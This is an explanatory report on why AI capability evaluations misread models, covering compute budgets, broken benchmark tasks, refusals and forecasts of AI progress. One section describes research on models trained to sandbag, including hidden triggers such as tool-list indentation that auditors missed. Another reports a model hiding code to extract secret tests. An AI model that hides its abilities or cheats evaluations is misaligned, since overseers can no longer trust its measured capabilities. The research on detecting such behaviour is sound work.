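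The gain from the new checkpoint is not part of the elicitation gap, because the weights changed and users of the April version could not have obtained it by using more compute at run time. Both results appear under the name "Mythos Preview", so a reader who saw only the name could easily attribute the whole change to better testing.

AISI said in April that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have gone further with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average progress levelled off within that budget, short of all 32 steps, so a larger budget might not have helped it much in that set-up. Neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected company, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

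### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

Setting a limit in dollars makes it easier to compare a test with what a user could afford. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models tested solved none.

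Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. Astra had solved two problems in the official run, which cost roughly $20,000. It solved five across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

Astra's successes were concentrated in five problems. It succeeded in all ten of its combined attempts at two of them, and in four of its ten combined attempts at the other three. All 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. About 7% of the 192 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the same number of attempts would have solved about a dozen problems instead of five.

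Astra's solutions to the three additional problems each cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so more attempts with a $300 limit per attempt might never have solved them. The limit therefore probably mattered as well as the number of attempts. But Epoch AI didn't change budgets and scaffolds systematically, so its results don't establish how much each contributed.

Even the official score depended on a correction to the budget. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test for *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so they used those of an older model. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that reached the intended $300 limit had used $545 to $572. Astra had also solved a third problem in that run, but it cost $405, which was over the limit, so they removed it from the score. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored three out of 68.

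AI may still be able to solve a problem that went unsolved at these budgets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. They include work by people and systems other than Astra, so we can't tell from them what Astra could have done with more money.

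### Testers' budgets and users' budgets

A test score therefore applies only to the budget used, which testers often choose to save money or make results comparable. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks cyber progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem for another set of unsolved problems. By contrast, AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program.

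Testers also have to divide their money among many tasks. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so five runs on each of its 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. An attacker who cares about only one target can spend the same sum on 355 attempts at it. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the defenders don't react. All five of the tester's runs on that task will fail 99.5% of the time, but the attacker has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

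Running every test at an attacker's budget would be very expensive. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets instead of a single figure. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know it is only a lower bound. Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This usually falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest cost per success is a better guide to the cost of an attack than the price of one run.

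### What cheaper compute does to an old model

Ord pointed out in 2025 that richer users can now buy better answers from the same model. OpenAI was then charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most run-time compute. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggested that a tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ calculations and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. That would undermine rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

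Ord acknowledged that many methods stop helping well before such a large increase. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a similar exchange rate, with about 25 times as much run-time compute needed to save a factor of ten in training compute. It also found that performance levelled off in every period it studied and that top scores still required large training runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training-compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but can't work alone.

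Ord argued that openly available models would be less useful, and less dangerous, if their users had to pay for a lot of run-time compute. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. If a model gains five points with each doubling of its token budget, a tenfold fall in the price per token will add about 17 points for a user who spends the same amount. The developer's original test result will then be out of date, even if nobody has changed the model or its scaffold.

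Using more tokens stops raising a model's score once the score levels off. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested there, had levelled off within 100 million tokens, so cheaper tokens alone would probably not raise it much. Cheaper compute matters more for models whose scores were still rising when testers reached their compute limit. On hacking tasks, most recent models' scores were still rising at that point.

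## Checks on whether the tests themselves read too low

Testers who give a model a good scaffold and plenty of tokens can still underestimate it if the test is faulty. For example, mistakes in the answer key lower the score, while questions the model saw during training raise it. Judging whether a reported score is too low requires knowing which faults the test has and how much each one raises or lowers the score.

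### Tasks that reject right answers

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier, grades each repair by running tests the model cannot see. OpenAI chose its 500 problems in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 candidates for faults. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

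In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one of these, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs, though its description covers only one.

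The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve any of them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that score. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed.

Broken tasks lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. Suppose the grader marks every right answer wrong on 20% of a test's tasks, and these tasks are as hard as the rest on average. A model that can do 10% of the tasks scores 8%, while one that can do 90% scores 72%. If Heron, the hypothetical model from the start, could do 60 of its 100 tasks, it would score 48 and appear below its threshold of 50.

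Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, when Epoch AI released a corrected version, the figure was 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

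A wrong answer key nearly always lowers scores, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. A test can therefore be good enough to compare models but poor at showing whether a model has reached a fixed threshold.

Other faults let wrong answers pass. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a different set of software tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers thought the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

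The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of the tasks are broken, so a model that failed every broken task could score at most 72.6%. The best model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, so adjusting for the share of broken tasks is not enough to find its true score.

### Refusals, early versions and deadlines

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may also refuse some tasks in a dangerous-capability test. If Heron refused 20 tasks and could have solved half of them, its score would be 10 tasks too low. Users may be able to get past the refusals. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point to growing evidence that much safety training only hides abilities, which people can often bring out again with cleverly written prompts.

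Testers can count explicit refusals in the transcripts or ask the developer for a version that refuses less. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR did not publish separate scores for the two, so the effect of refusals on its results is unknown.

Outside testers sometimes get an unfinished model. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. AISI's results with two versions of the same model, described in the previous section, suggest that the version tested can affect the results. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time for testing before release.

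That time is often short compared with the work involved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix needless failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, restarts runs that broke down, and checks whether the model cheated or needed more tokens. A tester with only a few days must skip some of this work. Skipping the practice tasks may lower the score with no sign that anything went wrong.

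### Tests with too few hard tasks

When a model saturates a test by solving every task, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. The model might have barely managed the hardest task or be able to do far harder ones, and its score would be the same.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public test was hard enough to measure how well it could write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two harder tests appeared within about a month. One of them, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, succeeded on 15.

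The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, and checks 16 stages of an attack separately. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview took full control of V8 under the same conditions, which it did in 21 cases. A test that ended with triggering the flaw would have hidden this difference. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on both tests, although the academics behind ExploitBench verified their results.

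METR's time horizons have a ceiling for a similar reason. METR estimates each horizon from a curve fitted to the model's results, and the estimate is reliable only if there are plenty of tasks around that length and beyond it. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of its 228 tasks take a skilled human 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

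METR could therefore report only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With five tasks at that length, solving three instead of two raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. METR thinks its tasks would still show that a much more capable model was better than existing ones, but not by how much. It is developing longer tasks.

These estimates were uncertain even below the ceiling. METR (2026) noted in January that its margins of error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. In March, METR (2026) examined how the choice of curve affects its estimates. A few failures on very easy tasks make its standard curve flatter, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter and 80% horizons up to twice as long.

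Developers can also consult staff who use the model, but their opinions may be weak evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little support for it, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

### Models trained to hide a skill

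Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so when it fails a test, researchers can't confirm that it lacks the skill. To check whether tests underestimate ability, they can train a model to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a skill they know it has, and then ask testers to recover that skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

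On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

When the locked model was trained on poor examples from a weaker model, it ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden level, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues considered this a weakness in Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on fine-tuning with examples from an earlier Claude model.

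The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise good answers but no examples of them. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

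In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made a hidden skill harder to recover. Besides a password-locked model, they built a "circuit-broken" one, whose training disrupts its internal processing unless the password is present. Better prompts recovered the skill from both models on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill at writing programs.

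In these experiments the testers knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied testers who lacked that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills by imitating a model about a ninth of their size, and another team tried to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. They reported that only Cedar was fit for release, although it was hiding its abilities on many tests.

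The other, Oak, hid only its hacking skill. Its "password" was two-space indentation in the list of available tools. It did well at hacking with that spacing and badly with the usual four spaces. Few testers would think to change the indentation.

Training the models on one correct example from the test restored the full performance of both Cedar and Oak. Training them to stop refusing did not, and neither did training them on examples from tests where they were not underperforming. In a second round, the testers could train the models but still classified only two of the five correctly. They ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking test, and that training would probably have exposed Oak.

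Honest models sometimes improved after the same training, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to a developer checking a threshold, who needs to know how high the model can score and can investigate separately why it scored lower before.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses the model's internal activity. The researchers compared the activity of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, when it was told to answer correctly and when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. They then switched off the heads whose links with related heads had weakened most. In all four models they tried, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random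 heads, and it lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points. The comparison requires the model to behave honestly some of the time, and a tester who suspects a hidden skill may not know how to make it do so.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to models that underperform without being trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite mild cases from earlier work, in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. A password lock is a simple rule added to a model that researchers have just trained to do the task well, so the skill may be unusually easy to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked very small models from the beginning of training, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own could be easier to catch if it reasons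 about this openly, or harder if it resists attempts to recover the skill.

The experiments show that prompting alone can miss a large ability, but not how often this happens. It is less clear that fine-tuning would succeed as well on other skills, particularly those that matter most for safety. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write correct examples to fine-tune it on.

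### Leaked answers and cheating

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found errors that could make scores too high. The problems come from public software projects, so models may have seen the fixes during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this in one case when given only the problem's ID.

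GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes. Memorised answers can therefore offset some of the points a model loses to unfair tests, and the final score does not show the size of either effect.

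Cheating can distort a result even more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and it reported three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon:

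| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating matters because it can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success.

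The usual rule gives too low a result if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes gives too high a result if it could not have solved them all. Discarding them assumes the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

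METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test results supplied by OpenAI.

The cheating is also evidence of ability. A model that extracts secret tests has found a security flaw, even if it has not done the programming task. It may be right to count such a run as a failure in a programming score, but it would be a mistake to ignore it when judging the model's hacking skill.

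### Which faults testers can correct

Broken tasks are among the easiest faults to correct. Reviewers can repair or remove them, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make such reviews much easier. Broken tasks also can't lower a score by more than their share of the test, which is about 16 points for the known flaws in SWE-bench Verified. When a model openly refuses tasks or testers have an outdated version, developers can usually fix the problem by giving testers the right model and enough time.

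A hidden skill can cause a much larger error. Fine-tuning can often correct the error, but only if testers have permission to train the model and either a good example or a way to recognise right answers. Outside testers may lack that permission or have it only in a restricted form, as METR did with GPT-4.

Testers cannot correct for cheating by changing the scoring rule, because they don't know what the model would have done without cheating. They have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Until they do, the error can be very large. The range for Sol, for example, is more than twentyfold.

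When a model saturates a test by solving nearly every task, the test can underestimate its ability by any amount, and only harder tasks can fix this. This does little harm when a threshold lies well within the test's range, because the model will be above the threshold anyway. It is dangerous when the threshold concerns something harder than any task in the test, such as weeks of independent research. Testers then need to have longer tasks ready before the model is ready to test, and they usually have to pay a skilled human to do a task to find out how long it takes.

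## Past forecasts of AI progress set against outcomes

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran an early contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected its readers' forecasts for 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025 and later graded it.

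The table gives median forecasts where the forecasters were a group. For a date, "too low" means that the event came sooner than forecast.

| Forecasters | When | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest | 2021 | Best score on MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind contest | 2021 | Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too low |
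| Hypermind contest | 2021 | Best score on adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model), June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Biology experts and superforecasters | Before April 2025 | AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low |
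| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Best OSWorld score (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
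| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Best RE-Bench score, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | 100% | About 65%, later nearer 75% | Too high |
| Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | 2025 | Novices with AI help who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
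| AI experts | Late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| AI experts | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 h 06 min by 8 May | Probably too low |

### Two early contests

When Steinhardt's forecasting contest opened in August 2021, the best model scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt considered aggressive. The best score in June 2022 was already 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

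Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high instead of too low. When scores jump like this, a single date is a poor test of a forecast. But the forecasters had clearly underestimated progress, because they didn't expect a score above 50% until about three years later.

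Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions, but this probably does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote that he had not reached the limit on that question. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

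People who had seen this jump did better the next time. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

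Steinhardt's forecasts were better than his reasoning. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, which raises scores, and that the next record-holder might have had less extra training on mathematics than Minerva, which lowers them.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 that now have answers. Four of those 38 were about AI results on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%.

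The participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They were also far too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

The four AI results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent. The same advances in language models raised all four, so anyone who failed to foresee those advances would have forecast too low on each.

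### Experts' forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025, months after the forecasts.

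This mattered because the same people had also estimated risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. A planner who accepted both the capability forecast and the risk estimates would have kept using 0.3% for at least five years after AI had reached that level.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's problems change over time and GPT-5.2's score is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. That set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted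 to about two correct answers and GPT-5.2's score to five. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but three different ones between them. The experts' 2026 forecast was too low by about three problems, a smaller error than reaching their 2030 forecast four years early suggests.

The panel's forecast of time horizons is the most recent. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

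If horizons double every four months, a 3.1-hour horizon grows to 3.4 hours in just over two weeks. METR published its next large update on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some abilities still growing exponentially. The panel's medians were therefore very probably too low, although METR's newest estimates are hard to compare with those the panel had in mind because METR has since added much longer tasks.

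The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to explain because it implied a sharp slowdown. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, reaching eight hours would take less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and less than ten months if it doubles every seven.

### When the trend itself changes

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of relying on their own judgment, but the trend may change. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one, so a forecaster who extended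 the slower trend for a year while the faster one held would be too low by a factor of about five.

AISI revised its figures for hacking tasks in the same direction. It first estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. By May 2026 the newest models had exceeded even the faster trend.

Growth probably sped up because developers changed how they train models. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forecaster's analysis of the new figures, attributes the faster growth to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1. Before 2024, most gains came from larger pretraining runs, and the fitted trend reflected how fast developers could enlarge them. Reinforcement learning still used little compute by comparison. If it takes up 0.1% of a developer's training compute, the developer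 can increase it a hundredfold and add only about 10% to the total. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have shown how much this increase would help.

Forecasts based on long trends are also slow to reflect a change in the growth rate. Suppose horizons double every seven months for five years and then every three months for one year. The average doubling time over the six years is 5.7 months. A forecaster using that average would expect horizons to grow about fourfold in the following year, but at the new rate they would grow sixteenfold.

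Measuring growth over a shorter period reveals the change sooner, but relies on few data points. When METR first raised the possibility of faster growth in 2025, it had data on only six models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that by early March her mid-January prediction for the 50% horizon looked clearly too low. The result that exceeded it was probably METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the previous leader's. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

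Extending the faster trend could lead forecasters to overestimate progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers can no longer increase reinforcement learning compute as cheaply once it takes up a large share of training compute.

Trend lines can work well when nothing much changes. ForecastBench scores AI models and people on how well they predict future events. In one comparison, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which they would close the gap in 15 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used this trend to project that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

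The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably matched superforecasters, close to the middle of that range. Superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat them in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI has not clearly beaten them yet, so that forecast is still open.

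### Forecasts that ran high

*AI 2027* described, in dated steps, how AI might take over AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by the same authors, relied partly on extending METR's trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it later revised to closer to 75%. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would come after about 37 months at 65% of the pace, or 32 months at 75%.

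That is too high, but not by much for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. The grade also depends on which measures it includes. A reader commenting on the project's assessment cited a METR finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half the repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If the maintainers decided what counted as success, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall from about 50 minutes to 8. One of the group's forecasters lengthened his timelines in May 2025, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened them slightly.

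Others also decided in 2025 that they had expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The Metaculus crowd's forecast date for a "weakly general" AI, defined as one that passes a fixed list of tests, also moved later and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. This shift suggests that the earlier forecasts were too early, but nobody can measure the error until a system passes the tests.

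Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also gives little support to forecasts of ever faster progress in public models. Growth in the best score nearly doubled in 2024, to about 15 points a year, and then stayed close to that rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Steady growth of 15 points a year from there would have put the best score at about 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. A forecast that growth would keep accelerating after 2024 would have been too high.

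The AI Digest survey is useful here because its 421 respondents expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The best score at the time of the survey was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* rates most of their benchmark forecasts as good. Respondents who expected such machines sooner forecast higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate.

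The respondents' forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, so it doubted that faulty problems had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit, described in the previous section, found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 problems (16%). The forecast may therefore have been too high more because of flaws in the test than because the respondents overestimated the models.

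On Cybench, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low, and the statistical forecast described earlier was 16 points too low. Some respondents based their low figures on the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so part of the error may come from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

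### Test scores and practical effects

The contrast between AI models' test results and their practical effect is sharpest in biology. At about the time o3 matched the virologists on a test, the non-profit Active Site was preparing a trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus used in research. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several AI models. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many participants would complete all three tasks.

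Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast of the success rate for the group with AI was 27%. The actual rate was 5.2%, or about four people. A true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters forecast 16%.

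Part of that error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasters overestimated novices in general. They expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed, and 6.6% did. But they also expected AI to add about 15 percentage points, and the trial found no significant difference. The trial tested mid-2025 models on beginners who had eight weeks, so its results don't establish how much newer models would help someone with laboratory experience.

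Respondents to the AI Digest survey erred in the other direction on a related question. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. But a company can raise a rating as a precaution, so this outcome is weaker evidence of a practical effect than the trial is.

Forecasters can also expect too little of AI outside tests. The AI Digest respondents forecast revenue of $16 billion for three developers, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an old starting point. The survey gave combined revenue of $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from a start of $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth,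 which was nearly fivefold. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

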